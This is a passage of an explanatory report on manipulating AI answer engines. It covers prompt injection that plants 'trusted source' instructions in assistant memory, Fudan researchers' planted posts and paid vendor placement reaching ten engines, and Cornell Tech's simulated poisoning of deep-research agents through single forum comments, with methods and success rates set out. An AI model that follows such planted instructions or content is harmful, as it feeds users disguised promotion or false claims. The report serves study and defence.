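It is also unclear whether the lists backfire. Their publishers were recommended in 99 of the 323 cases, and an unknown company might have had no chance without a list. But Ray found that the successful publishers were usually established brands, which Google might have recommended anyway. Testing this would require some companies to remove their lists while similar companies kept theirs.

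Ray also examined more than 40 websites that had lost search traffic from about January 20, 2026, and thinks Google demoted sites that relied heavily on such lists. Some sites had hundreds or thousands of these lists. Most had also mass-produced AI text or used other questionable tactics, so the losses can't be attributed to the lists alone. Ray's business includes helping penalized companies recover, so Ray has unusual access to such cases and a commercial interest in the subject.

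### Where optimization ends

The best defense of GEO is that readers can't use accurate information if an engine can't find it. For example, a manufacturer may publish correct specifications in a form the engine's software can't extract. Fixing the page helps the manufacturer and gives the reader a better answer. Google encourages this kind of work, along with first-hand reviews and up-to-date business details.

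Practitioners also have reason not to rely only on Google's advice. In BuzzStream's *AI Search Tactics That Will Bite You Later with Lily Ray*, Ray calls much of the industry's pushback valid, because Google will never explain how to manipulate its results and frames its guidance around what to avoid. A company that follows only official guidance may miss legitimate tactics that work.

*Position* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, distinguishes benign from malicious GEO by truthfulness. Benign work makes facts clearer, adds genuine references and helps engines find relevant evidence. Malicious work invents statistics or endorsements, or hides commands to the model. Both kinds aim for visibility, but malicious work is not constrained by honesty.

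Google gives more weight to a page's purpose. In its guide, it tells site owners that creating a separate page for every variation of a query, mainly to manipulate rankings or AI responses, violates its policy on mass-produced content. It also calls inauthentic mentions on other sites less helpful than they might seem, which is milder than calling them spam.

Germain's post fails both tests, since it was false and its purpose was to fool the engines. A self-promotional list is harder to classify. Every fact in it may be true, and "best" is an opinion a company can sincerely hold about its own product. Such a list could pass the test of truthfulness, but it often fails the test of purpose, especially when a company publishes hundreds of them. Google had warned against self-serving lists by the spring, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *April May 2026 Google Webmaster Report* (2026),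 but its spam policies still don't name them.

Neither test covers what the answer engine does to the list. The list becomes misleading when the engine omits the author's identity and the ranking looks like the engine's independent judgment, so part of the remedy has to be in the answer itself.

### Disclosure and outside audits

US consumer-protection rules already require advertisers to identify paid advertising, but companies can use GEO to put the same promotion into reviews and forum posts that a model uses as evidence. If hidden promotion gets more attention than open advertising, companies have a reason to hide it. Wen and colleagues therefore propose that answer engines show readers a label whenever a source behind an important claim carries a clear commercial signal, such as an affiliate link or a sponsorship tag in the page's code. They would also extend the US disclosure rules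 to AI answers.

One objection is that labels will be unreliable and will make readers distrust accurate information. Wen and colleagues answer that engines should label only the clearest cases, test the wording on users, and explain that a commercial link doesn't make a claim wrong. This would reduce false alarms but miss the worst offenders, because a company that secretly pays for a forum post won't tag it as sponsored. Self-promotional lists often lack such tags too, but an engine could catch many of them by checking whether a cited website belongs to the seller of a product the engine recommends.

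The researchers think disclosure would still be necessary with better technical defenses. A filter against false documents isn't designed to reject a page that is accurate but commercially motivated.

Their other main proposal is regular auditing by outsiders. An auditor would ask several engines a fixed set of questions every day for two weeks and then weekly, recording the answers and citations. The records would show which sites gain influence and whether they keep it. Wen and colleagues estimate that a black-box audit costs roughly $50 to $300, although their estimates for GPT-5.4 with web search range from $325 for 10,000 queries to $975 for 30,000.

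They also ran a small test of how much citations depend on wording. They asked seven models 30 questions and a paraphrase of each, then compared the websites cited in the two answers. If *A* and *B* are the two sets of websites, the difference between them is

distance = 1 − |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

If two answers each cite four websites and share one, they cite seven different websites in total, so the distance is 1 − 1/7 = 0.86. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 0.87. All three Gemini models cited a different set of websites for every paraphrase. GPT-5.4 did so for 83% of the questions, and the older GPT-4o did so for 13%.

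The researchers don't describe repeating the identical question for comparison. Since citations also vary between identical runs, the test can't separate the effect of wording from chance, though it does support their case for repeated measurement. Their cheap audits also rely on APIs, and ChatGPT's API is a poor guide to which pages its website cites.

### Recommendation poisoning

Some companies skip the search engine and try to influence a person's assistant directly. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes websites with a button that offers to summarize an article with AI. The button opens the visitor's assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the article and remember the website as a trusted source. If the assistant saves that instruction, it may favor the company in later conversations about other things.

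Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers found 50 different requests of this type from 31 real businesses, including some in health and finance. Free software had made the buttons easy to add. The researchers found the links in email traffic, so their count doesn't measure how common the buttons are on the web. They give no success rate, but say that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviors reported earlier no longer worked in Microsoft's Copilot.

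A planted page can influence anyone who asks, but it has to be retrieved again for each new question. Recommendation poisoning is a form of prompt injection that stores an instruction in the assistant's memory. It affects only the person who clicked, and once the instruction is stored, it doesn't depend on search rankings. The user can delete the instruction in the memory settings if they notice it. An outside audit of the kind Wen and colleagues propose would miss the poisoning, because the auditor's assistant would not have the same memory.

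## Fudan University's planted posts on ten answer engines

Germain's test showed that one page can fool a commercial engine, but it had no control condition and no success rate. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) supplied much of what was missing. The researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai opened ordinary accounts on public websites, published posts about subjects they had mostly invented, and asked ten answer engines about those subjects every day. They used the engines' public interfaces, so they saw roughly what other users see. In one experiment, three posts per subject were enough to get a citation from at least one engine for nine out of ten invented subjects.

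### A map of 17,211 citations

To decide where to publish, the researchers first checked which websites each engine cites. In March 2026, they asked each engine 120 questions, once each. The questions were divided equally among products, technical documentation, news and opinions, and about half were in Chinese. Four of the engines serve mainly the English-language web: ChatGPT, Google's AI search, Grok and Perplexity. The other six are Chinese: Doubao (from ByteDance), Wenxin (Baidu), Yuanbao (Tencent), Qwen (Alibaba), Kimi and DeepSeek.

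The answers contained 17,211 citations of 6,356 websites. Grok supplied more than a third of the citations because it cited 52 pages per question on average, while Qwen cited six or seven.

Some engines rely far more heavily on a few sites than others. Just 20 websites received 70.8% of Wenxin's citations, while DeepSeek's top 20 received only 20.5%. Wenxin's most-cited site, with 20.0% of its citations, was Baijiahao, Baidu's self-publishing platform. ChatGPT's was Wikipedia, with 3.2%. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) also found moderate concentration on English-language engines, where the 25 most-cited sites received 30% of ChatGPT's citations, 32% of Perplexity's, 28% of Gemini's and 16% of Microsoft Copilot's. Someone who wants to reach Wenxin's users therefore has an obvious place to publish, unlike someone who wants to reach ChatGPT's.

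The engines also differ in which sites they cite most often. For each pair of engines, Liu and colleagues divided the number of sites on both top-20 lists by the number on either. The average was 0.20, which is about the same as two lists sharing six or seven of their 20 sites. Overlap was generally lower between a Chinese engine and an English-language one. The Chinese engines rarely cited leading English-language sites apart from technical ones such as GitHub, and only Wenxin cited Baijiahao. But most of the sites Kimi cited had English titles, and all ten engines cited SMZDM, a Chinese site for shopping advice.

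Ownership accounts for part of the pattern. Wenxin gave 24.4% of its citations to Baidu's own sites, 13.7 times the share those sites received from other engines. Doubao gave 25.9% to ByteDance's sites, 13.5 times their share from other engines. The companies may deliberately favor their own sites or may have better access to them, but the map doesn't show which.

Real query logs are private, so the researchers wrote their own questions. They don't claim the mix matches what people ask, and a different mix would change the percentages.

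### Who can publish on the cited sites

On average, 8.2 of the ten sites that each engine cited most let ordinary users publish. This figure counts sites, not pages, so YouTube is included even if the cited links lead to a national broadcaster's channel. A new account's videos may be much less likely to be cited than the broadcaster's.

In April, the researchers tested how hard it is for a newcomer to publish on 22 of the cited platforms. They tried to open three accounts on each and publish up to 20 harmless posts per account. Fifteen platforms had low or medium barriers both to opening an account and to posting. On 18, posts went through review within minutes or with no visible delay. Most of the Chinese platforms asked for a phone number, while several English-language ones needed only an email address.

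Some popular sources were much harder to post on. Toutiao, ByteDance's news platform and Doubao's most-cited site, accepted articles only from accounts with at least 1,000 followers. Yahoo published only articles from its media partners. Reddit required reputation points, which users earn from other users' votes, and its communities often delete newcomers' posts. Sohu, a Chinese news portal that carried some of the most successful posts in the later experiments, required real-name identification. Readers of the AI answer won't see the identity a planter may have to give Sohu.

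Liu and colleagues call this mismatch a "citation–governance gap". A platform such as Sohu checks posts against its own rules, which weren't written with AI answers in mind. The engine then presents a post as evidence, although the engine doesn't control who can publish on the platform.

### How markers trace an answer to a post

An engine's answer can change for many reasons, so the researchers marked every post with made-up names, report numbers or statistics that appeared nowhere else. An answer that repeats one of these markers must have drawn on one of the posts, directly or through a copy, even if it doesn't link to any of them.

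Before publishing, they checked that the engines knew nothing about each invented subject. They defined prior knowledge as

prior knowledge = (1/10) × Σ *Sᵢ*

where *Sᵢ* is 1 if engine *i* gives at least one specific factual claim about the subject and 0 otherwise. The score had to be below 0.05. With ten engines, the smallest score above zero is 0.1, so the rule really means that none of them could know anything. For subjects that people already discuss online, the researchers applied the same test to the markers instead.

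After the posts went online, Liu and colleagues measured two rates. The cite rate is the share of answers that link to at least one of the posts, and the marker rate is the share that repeat at least one marker. Software looked for exact matches, and two researchers then reviewed possible paraphrases. Neither rate is quite an attack success rate, because an answer can repeat a false statistic without endorsing it, as Dahal and Xiong found in the laboratory. Liu and colleagues state that they did not measure accuracy or persuasion.

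### Nine posts on each of three subjects

For the baseline experiment, the researchers selected the site each engine cited most among those they could publish on. Some engines had the same top site, so there were nine platforms for ten engines. On each platform, the researchers published one article about each of three subjects, for a total of 27 articles.

The articles covered an invented engineering protocol for spacecraft fuel tanks, a real debate about whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years, and an invented ergonomic keyboard. ChatGPT drafted them and the researchers edited them, using the kinds of subheadings, questions with answers, statistics and quotations that GEO consultants recommend. For seven days, the researchers asked each engine the same five questions about each subject.

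Eight of the ten engines, all except Qwen and DeepSeek, cited a post about the invented protocol within the week. Doubao first did so on the first day and Yuanbao on the last.

### Why 62.9% and 17.5% are both correct

Over the week, the researchers collected 1,004 answers about the three subjects, of which 176 (17.5%) cited a post and 75 (7.5%) repeated a marker. The paper also reports higher rates for the invented protocol, one of the three subjects, with 62.9% of answers citing a post and 32.2% repeating a marker. These higher rates count each engine's answers only from the day it first cited a post.

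Yuanbao's cite rate depends heavily on which day the count starts. The engine first cited the protocol on day seven, when all five of its answers linked to a post. Its cite rate after first citation is therefore 100%, although its 30 or so earlier answers contained no links. The rate after first citation also excludes engines that never cited a post, so they can't lower it.

The table shows both measures for the protocol. The last column is the number of citing answers divided by 35, the number of answers the researchers planned to collect from each engine (five questions on each of seven days). A few answers are missing, so the true shares may be slightly higher.

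| Engine | Answers from first citation onward | Cited a post | Repeated a marker | Cited a post, whole week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 35 | 86% | 66% | 86% |
| Grok | 32 | 94% | 53% | 86% |
| Wenxin | 25 | 64% | 48% | 46% |
| Google AI | 33 | 45% | 6% | 43% |
| Kimi | 20 | 65% | 50% | 37% |
| Perplexity | 35 | 37% | 0% | 37% |
| ChatGPT | 20 | 35% | 10% | 20% |
| Yuanbao | 5 | 100% | 0% | 14% |
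| Qwen | 0 | – | – | 0% |
| DeepSeek | 0 | – | – | 0% |

Across all ten engines, about 37% of the week's answers about the protocol cited a post. This is the better estimate of how often someone picking an engine and a day at random would have seen a post cited. The 62.9% figure is closer to what users of a susceptible engine see once it has found the posts, so it is more relevant to a campaign that stays online for months, but it is not the chance that a new post succeeds.

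The table also lists citation and adoption separately. Perplexity linked to the posts in 13 answers but repeated none of their markers, while most of the Doubao answers that cited a post also used its content. A marketer who counted only links would greatly overestimate the posts' influence on Perplexity's answers.

### The debate and the keyboard

The posts had far less effect on the other two subjects.

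| Subject | Engines that cited a post | Cited, after first citation | Repeated a marker, after first citation | Cited, whole week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented protocol | 8 of 10 | 63% | 32% | about 37% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36% | 5% | about 9% |
| Debate about programmers | 3 of 10 | 19% | 4% | about 5% |

The obvious explanation is competition from other pages. No other page described the protocol, but engines could answer questions about AI and programmers from the many articles already on the web. The keyboard, like the protocol, was made up, but the researchers asked shoppers' questions about suitable uses, comparisons and whether to buy, which pages about real keyboards can help answer.

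Liu and colleagues don't claim to have isolated this cause, because the subjects also differed in content and in the purpose of the questions. Qwen's results also don't fit a simple explanation based on competition. It never cited the protocol, which had no competition, but cited the keyboard posts in 20 of 35 answers and the posts about programmers in 10 of 35.

The researchers chose mostly obscure subjects so they could trace the effects and avoid harming anyone. They point out that the programmer posts earned some citations despite the existing discussion, but only 3 answers after the first citation repeated a marker from those posts. They think popular commercial or political subjects might require more posts, older accounts or more engagement from other users.

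### Three posts on each of ten invented subjects

The result might not have held for subjects other than the one invented protocol, so the researchers repeated the test with ten more invented subjects, including a toy, a television show, a theme park and a bookstore. They published three posts about each, one each on Sohu, YouTube and CSDN, a Chinese site for programmers. These three sites had been the strongest channels in the baseline. They then asked every engine three questions about each subject daily for a week, which gave 2,100 answers.

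Engines cited or repeated material from the posts for nine of the ten subjects. This test is lenient because one answer out of 210 counted as success, and with only ten subjects the 95% confidence interval runs from 60% to 98%. The rates over all answers are more informative. Engines cited a post in 32.4% of answers and repeated a marker in 28.8%. These rates include every engine and every day, so they are comparable to the 37% for the protocol but not to the 62.9%.

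Three posts therefore did almost as well as nine had, and the marker rate was higher than the protocol's whole-week rate of about 19%. The subjects and questions differed, so this doesn't prove that the other six posts were useless, but it suggests that very few posts are enough for an invented subject.

Results varied widely among the subjects. Posts about an invented photography project reached eight engines, and 58.1% of the answers about the project cited one, while posts about a scented storage box reached no engines. The engines appear to have misread or rewritten the box's name, so they probably searched for the wrong thing. Query rewriting can thus keep an engine from finding a planted page even when no other pages compete with it.

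DeepSeek cited none of the posts in either experiment. *GEOHunter* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traced articles by a commercial Chinese posting network into the answers of nine engines. It also found that DeepSeek cited pages linked to the network or its clients least often. Neither study explains why.

An independent experiment found a similar overall rate. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) created 56 data voids and published only one page for each. They then questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro in neutral, excited and skeptical tones. The page's content or link appeared in 31% of cases. Skeptical wording helped only slightly, and only 26.8% of the answers that used or cited a page included a warning about it.

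Both studies assume that somebody asks about the planted subject, but nobody would normally ask about a theme park that doesn't exist. Guerra and colleagues suppose that the attacker has already mentioned the subject to people elsewhere, for example in a parents' forum, and urged them to look it up. None of the success rates here include the effort that takes.

### The choice of platform

The map predicts that a post on a site the engine often cites should do better than the same post elsewhere. To test this, the researchers wrote pairs of articles about five little-known travel destinations. The articles in each pair had the same structure and length but made conflicting claims, so the researchers could tell their markers apart. They posted one article on a platform the engines often cited and the other on a platform the engines rarely or never cited.

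In all five pairs, the post on the favored platform was the first to appear in an answer. The researchers then kept adding posts on the other platform and recorded

*T* = the smallest number of posts after which any engine cites one or repeats its marker

The best result for a less favored platform was *T* = 20, on a platform that had received only three citations in the whole map. The worst result was on a self-hosted WordPress site, where 40 posts received no citations within a week.

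Liu and colleagues write in their abstract that one article on a favored platform had greater impact than over 20 posts elsewhere. That claim goes further than their experiment, which recorded when each side first appeared but not how much influence it had afterward. They also warn against treating the result as a fixed ratio of posts to articles, because the destinations, platforms, claims and indexing speed all varied between pairs.

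The WordPress result may also have a simple explanation. If no search engine had indexed the site, none of the 40 posts could have been retrieved. Guerra and colleagues found that independent sites can work. Their middle category of visibility, below older, established domains, was for new domains that they had submitted to search engines by hand. Planted content appeared in 42.3% of cases across those two categories, so the remaining sites, which were new and left for search engines to discover, must have done much worse. One post was enough on Germain's personal website, which already existed.

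Commercial posts provide better evidence for the effect of platforms. Tang and colleagues looked at 453 accounts that had published articles on two Chinese platforms for nine clients, all real businesses. Of the 62 accounts on Baijiahao, 13 (21%) were cited by at least one engine, compared with only 4 of the 391 (1%) on Bilibili, a video site that also hosts articles. Baijiahao supplied 27% of Wenxin's citations in that test, slightly more than in the Fudan map. The comparison is observational, and the accounts may have differed in other ways, but the gap is large.

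A post planted on the right platform gets the credibility that the engine assigns to that platform. Domain reputation is therefore a weak defense when anyone can post on the domain, because a rule that rates Baijiahao as reliable gives the same rating to an account opened there yesterday.

### From one post to twenty

For the volume test, the researchers invented six pieces of advanced military equipment and posted a different number of articles about each on Sohu. They then asked all ten engines five questions about each invention and counted the citations of their posts.

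| Posts on Sohu | Citations, all engines | Citations per post |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 24.0 |
| 2 | 61 | 30.5 |
| 5 | 65 | 13.0 |
| 10 | 80 | 8.0 |
| 15 | 98 | 6.5 |
| 20 | 128 | 6.4 |

Twenty times as many posts brought 5.3 times as many citations, but the pattern varied by engine. Citations on Grok rose with each increase in posts, while those on Wenxin and Doubao peaked at 15 posts. Google's engine cited only the inventions with the fewest posts, and ChatGPT and Qwen cited none of them.

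The main weakness is that each row describes a different invention, which the researchers published at a different time, so the invention's name or the timing may explain part of any difference between rows. They chose this design because adding posts about one invention over several weeks would have given the earlier posts longer to be indexed. Citations rose from 24 with one post to 61 with two, but barely changed with five, which suggests that the effects of name and timing were substantial. Liu and colleagues therefore describe the result as an association.

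The result for the single post is the most striking. If the researchers put each of the five questions to each of the ten engines once, as their description suggests, 24 of the 50 answers cited that post. The study counts a page at most once per answer.

Fifty answers produced 128 citations, so many of the answers must have cited several of the posts. The total therefore doesn't measure how many people the posts reached. Beyond a certain point, extra posts lengthen the list of links under an answer instead of reaching more people. The longer list may still help the planter, because a reader who sees four links could reasonably take them for four independent sources.

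For real brands, volume may matter even less. In the commercial network that Tang and colleagues studied, clients with more articles were no more likely to be named in answers. The correlation was −0.26 among 14 clients with sustained campaigns (not statistically significant) and −0.002 among another 40. This contradicts the idea that a company can get into an answer simply by paying for more posts. It doesn't show that publishing has no effect, because weak brands may buy more articles because they need them more.

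### Citations that outlive their pages

The researchers kept querying the engines about the 27 baseline articles for 15 days. After taking the measurements on day 11, they deleted every article and monitored the engines' answers for the remaining four days.

After the posts were deleted, the engines cited them less often but did not stop completely. Doubao still cited the posts about the protocol on each of the four days, and several other engines occasionally did too. The engines had stopped citing the posts about programmers by day 12. Qwen cited the posts about the keyboard before the deletion, while Yuanbao and Doubao cited them afterward.

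The likely reason is that engines work from stored copies of pages, which their operators take time to update or drop. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, measured one part of this delay by changing pages on their own servers and checking what the search tools of several AI companies reported. OpenAI's, Anthropic's and xAI's tools kept copies of pages and reused them for other users. Answers could reflect an old version for 30 minutes to a day or more. The tools largely ignored websites' instructions about how long a copy may be kept.

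That could explain a citation the day after a deletion, but a citation four days after probably also requires an outdated search index. The explanation is uncertain for Doubao in particular, because Chen, Canini and colleagues did not measure how it stores pages. The Fudan test ended too early to show how long the citations would have lasted.

If a victim of false claims gets a post taken down, answer engines may still repeat the claims for a while. Readers will also find those answers harder to check, because the link now leads to a missing page.

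### Thirteen vendors and a $14 purchase

Between January 2025 and March 2026, Liu and colleagues also found 13 GEO vendors that sell this kind of placement, eight serving the Chinese market and five the English-language market. Advertised entry prices ranged from $280 a year to $1,130 a month in the Chinese market and from $29 to $2,500 a month in the English-language one.

The paper's list of advertised services shows that all 13 vendors offered to produce or rewrite content and ten offered to monitor AI answers, although its text gives slightly different totals. Six vendors, all Chinese, offered to publish a client's material across several platforms. The survey was not a random sample and records only what vendors claimed, but it suggests that the English-language vendors mainly sold software and writing, while many Chinese vendors also charged for publishing the posts.

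To test whether such a service works, the researchers bought the cheapest option from one Chinese vendor for $14. They posed as scientists who wanted more attention for a publication and asked the vendor to promote an imaging technique they had made up. No answer engine or search engine had any information about the technique beforehand.

The Fudan researchers paid the vendor at 18:16. By 18:44, it had published 13 posts: five on Sohu, four on Toutiao, two on the news site Yidianzixun, and one each on CSDN and Zhihu. At 19:44, 88 minutes after the payment, Doubao cited one of the Sohu posts and repeated its markers. The posts cost about $1.08 each.

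The vendor used established accounts that had posted about unrelated products and services. This probably explains how it could publish on Toutiao, where the researchers' new accounts did not meet the follower requirement. Requirements that block new accounts may therefore add little to the cost for someone willing to pay a vendor.

This was one purchase about one invented subject, and the researchers verified a citation on only one engine. They present it as proof that paid posts can reach an engine's answers, and say it can't be used to estimate how often such purchases work. A client with a real product would face competitors, and the keyboard results suggest that the same 13 posts would then have much less effect.

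The purchase revealed some warning signs that an engine or platform could look for, such as accounts that suddenly change subject and near-identical posts that appear on several sites within minutes. Liu and colleagues have not tested how well these signs would work or how many honest publishers they would wrongly flag. An answer shows only the link, so nobody can tell from it whether someone paid for the page.

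The researchers reported their findings to the operators of all ten engines, and six acknowledged them. The researchers deleted the posts from their own experiments within four weeks of each phase, but could only ask the vendor and the platforms to remove the 13 posts they had bought.

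## Cornell Tech's attack on deep-research agents through forum comments

The Fudan researchers published new posts and waited for the engines to find them. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026), from Cornell Tech, studies a more direct method, adding a sentence to a forum page that AI agents already retrieve. In a simulation with three open-source agents, changing one page per topic put an invented product into 22% to 37% of the reports.

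### What a deep-research agent does

A deep-research agent is an answer engine that runs many searches for one question and writes a long report with citations. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity all offer one. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into four stages. The agent first splits the question into smaller ones and writes search queries for them. It then fetches pages, decides which claims are credible, and writes the report. It usually repeats the early stages, because what it reads affects what it searches for next. Commercial agents can visit hundreds of pages in a few minutes to tens of minutes.

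An agent's many searches should help protect the reader, provided that different searches lead to different pages. An attacker can't predict dozens of queries that the agent writes itself. A planted page also has to compete with many honest ones, and an agent that doubts a claim can look for confirmation. Luo and colleagues cite work in which honest pages often diluted the effect of a single planted one, and repeated searching also weakened the PoisonedRAG attack.

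### The same pages for differently worded questions

To test that, the Cornell researchers wrote 16 basic questions on 11 topics, such as brunch in Detroit, antivirus software, dating apps for divorced men over 50, and how to cancel an Xfinity internet contract. GPT-5.1 reworded each question ten times, for a total of 176 questions in 11 clusters. The researchers gave these questions to three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, all of which used Google results and GPT-4o-mini.

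They then counted how often each page came back within a cluster. For a page *u* and a cluster of questions *C*, the count is

recurrence(*u*) = Σ 1[*u* ∈ *R*(*q*)]

The sum runs over the questions *q* in *C*, and *R*(*q*) is the set of pages the agent retrieved for *q*. The researchers called a page recurring if its count was at least 2.

Suppose 11 people ask about brunch in 11 different ways. One Reddit thread turns up for seven of them, a second for three and a third for one, so the first two threads are recurring. Someone who comments on the first thread can reach seven of the 11 people without knowing how any of them phrased the question. Commenting on the second thread as well would reach at most three more people, and none if all three had also received the first thread.

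Pages from eight sites with user-generated content, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, made up 17% to 23% of what the agents retrieved. Reddit supplied more than half of those pages. STORM had 163 recurring user-generated pages, Co-STORM had 54 and OmniThink had 40. Each agent had at least one recurring page in at least 10 of the 11 clusters. The most frequent page came up for 16 questions on STORM, 13 on Co-STORM and 11 on OmniThink. STORM and Co-STORM shared 37 recurring pages, about a fifth of the distinct recurring pages across the two agents, so one comment could reach users of both.

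The researchers chose topics on which community advice is useful and manipulation could be profitable, rather than sampling from everything people ask. Results still varied widely among these topics. STORM found 48 recurring user-generated pages about Xfinity, but only one about weight-loss supplements.

### One added sentence

To exploit this recurrence, the attacker finds a page that an agent retrieves for many questions on a topic and adds a short recommendation to it. The attacker needs only an account that can comment on or edit the page, whereas the PoisonedRAG attacker could write directly to the document store. The page already ranks well, so the attacker doesn't have to compete for a place in the search results.

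Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov considered it unethical to publish false recommendations, so they simulated the attack without changing the live web. Their software intercepted the results from each agent's search tool. If the results included the chosen page, the software added the planted text before passing them to the agent.

The simulated attacker had some advantages. The researchers picked the target page from each agent's own earlier searches on the same questions. GPT-4o-mini wrote the promotional text after seeing 80% of the questions in the cluster, then shortened it to about 13 words. The attacker didn't know the exact question, but knew the topic and how people tend to ask about it. In Indicator's *How to poison AI research agents*, Triedman put the cost of such tests at two cents per run.

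The table shows the results when the researchers altered one page per cluster.

| Agent | Retrieved the page | Cited the page | Named the invented product | Named it, if the page was retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 55.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 34.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

The first three percentage columns are shares of all runs, and the last is a share of the runs in which the agent retrieved the altered page. Co-STORM retrieved the page in 60.6% of runs and named the product in 50.6% of those, so 30.7% of all its reports named the product (0.606 × 0.506 = 0.307). No report named an invented product unless the agent had retrieved the altered page, so the planted text caused the mentions.

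The paper's best-known figure, 38% to 51%, matches the last column of its results tables, which gives how often a report named the product once the agent had retrieved the page. The abstract describes the figure as the share of reports that cited the planted text, a description Luo and colleagues repeat, while the introduction describes it differently. Across all reports, 34% to 61% cited the page and 22% to 37% named the product. Triedman told Indicator that the success rate was 20% to 40%, which is close to the share of all reports that named the product.

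A mention is also a weaker result than a changed answer. The researchers counted both a report in which the agent presented an invented dating app as the top choice and one in which it listed an invented cryptocurrency after Bitcoin and several other real ones.

### More pages and longer threads

The researchers also altered the three most frequent pages in each cluster, and then every page from the most frequent community, such as one Reddit forum. In a final version, they gave the agents whole Reddit threads and added about 130 words of planted text to the end of three. The table shows the share of all reports that named the product, with the rate after retrieval in parentheses.

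| What the researchers altered | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| One page, about 13 words | 30.7% (50.6%) | 37.1% (48.6%) | 21.7% (37.8%) |
| Three pages, about 13 words each | 40.9% (61.9%) | 45.8% (52.4%) | 32.8% (41.7%) |
| A whole community, about 13 words per page | 40.7% (61.0%) | 51.4% (56.9%) | 20.0% (23.1%) |
| Three full threads, about 130 words each | 18.8% (52.5%) | 30.7% (40.6%) | 18.3% (29.7%) |

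Tripling the number of altered pages raised success much less than threefold, because the agents often retrieved the pages for the same questions. For Co-STORM, the chance of retrieving at least one altered page rose only from 60.6% to 66.1%.

The abstract's second main result has a similar problem. The abstract reports citation rates of 30% to 53% for poisoning an entire Reddit forum with text that made up 0.5% to 4% of what the agents retrieved. Those rates match the last row of the table, which covers three threads, and they measure how often the agents named the product after retrieval. The agents named it in 18% to 31% of all reports.

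The test with full threads is more realistic. Reddit blocks the simple page requests that these agents send, so in the main experiment the agents saw only the search engine's excerpt of about 25 words, to which the researchers had attached the planted sentence. On the real web, the search engine would first have to select that sentence from a thread of perhaps a thousand words. In the full-thread test, the planted text came at the very end, the worst position for an attacker, and still got into nearly a fifth or more of the reports.

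Much of the difference between the agents comes from which retrieved passages they keep. Co-STORM adds every excerpt it retrieves to its notes, so it cited the altered page every time it found it. OmniThink keeps only the three passages closest in meaning to each section of its report, which often leaves out the planted text.

Results also varied by topic. When Co-STORM retrieved the altered page, it named the invented restaurant in 89% of its reports on brunch, but the invented cryptocurrency in only 30% of those on investing. STORM never named the cryptocurrency. The researchers suspect that language models are more skeptical of an unknown cryptocurrency than of an unknown roadside-assistance company, though each topic had few questions. On the Xfinity questions, 8 planted words were usually enough for a citation but often too few for a recommendation. At about 21 words, Co-STORM named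 the product every time it retrieved the page, and STORM did so 89% of the time. Longer texts added little or nothing.

Most of these questions were not narrow. A comment shares its thread's rank, so a subject's popularity protects it less than the Fudan results might suggest.

The simulation left out moderation and the delay before a search engine indexes a new comment. On the real Reddit, the planted text would have to stay up long enough for an agent to find it.

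### What the study measured on OpenAI's and Google's agents

The Cornell researchers couldn't alter the searches that OpenAI Deep Research and Gemini Deep Research run on their companies' servers, so they asked both agents the 176 questions and examined the citations, without attacking any commercial product.

Of the 5,157 citations by Gemini's agent, 623 (12.1%) were to user-generated pages. These included 102 recurring pages, with at least one in every cluster. The agent cited one YouTube video about canceling Xfinity 19 times. Only three of the 748 citations by OpenAI's agent (0.4%) were to user-generated pages.

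These counts capture only part of an agent's exposure to forums, because it may read a page without citing it. Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT's ordinary search does this with Reddit. OpenAI's agent may therefore read forums despite its low figure, and Gemini's higher figure doesn't show that a planted comment would have changed its reports. The researchers think Gemini's agent is vulnerable too, which is plausible but untested. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* goes further and applies the findings to the agents behind ChatGPT and Google's AI search. Luo and colleagues reviewed 34 studies of attacks and defenses in this field and found none that had tested poisoning from start to finish on a commercial product.

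### Supplements and the biohackers forum

The researchers also tested the attack on health questions, where a false recommendation could injure someone. They turned posts from Reddit forums about supplements into 460 questions on whether to take a compound, whether it is safe and what other people had experienced. Most of the compounds had little evidence behind them and no approval from the US Food and Drug Administration for the use in question. The planted text was an anecdote from a supposed user who had switched to a compound that the researchers had invented.

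Co-STORM retrieved an altered page for 99 of the questions (21.5%) and cited it for 97. It named the invented compound in 46 reports, which is 10% of all reports and 46% of those in which it had found the planted text. When it found the planted text, it used it about as often as in the main experiment, but it found it much less often because the questions were more varied.

Companies were already trying something similar. In *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, Koebler (2026) reported on June 3 that the moderators of r/biohackers, a large Reddit forum about supplements and experimental drugs, had barred new posts on hormone replacement therapy and peptides, short chains of amino acids that some people inject to build muscle or slow aging. The Cornell paper describes the ban as following the release of its first draft, but the moderators blamed companies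 that used the forum to influence AI answers.

The moderators moved these discussions into weekly threads rather than banning them completely, according to PPC Land's *Peptide brands are gaming Reddit to steer ChatGPT and Google answers* (2026). They described campaigns that open with a broad question likely to attract many genuine replies, and then use accounts with ordinary-looking histories to mention a brand. One moderator worried about punishing honest members by mistake. This rule makes new threads easier to supervise, but it doesn't remove older threads, which an agent may still retrieve.

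Moderators have little evidence of manipulation when the planted text is a single sentence. Zhang told 404 Media that a planted restaurant tip looks like any other, and a forum can't ban restaurant recommendations. Triedman argued that the agents rely on the judgment of volunteer moderators while companies make those volunteers' work harder. Reddit replied that it has 20 years of experience removing manipulated content, and that such campaigns can backfire when users notice them.

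### Blocking sources, filtering inputs and filtering outputs

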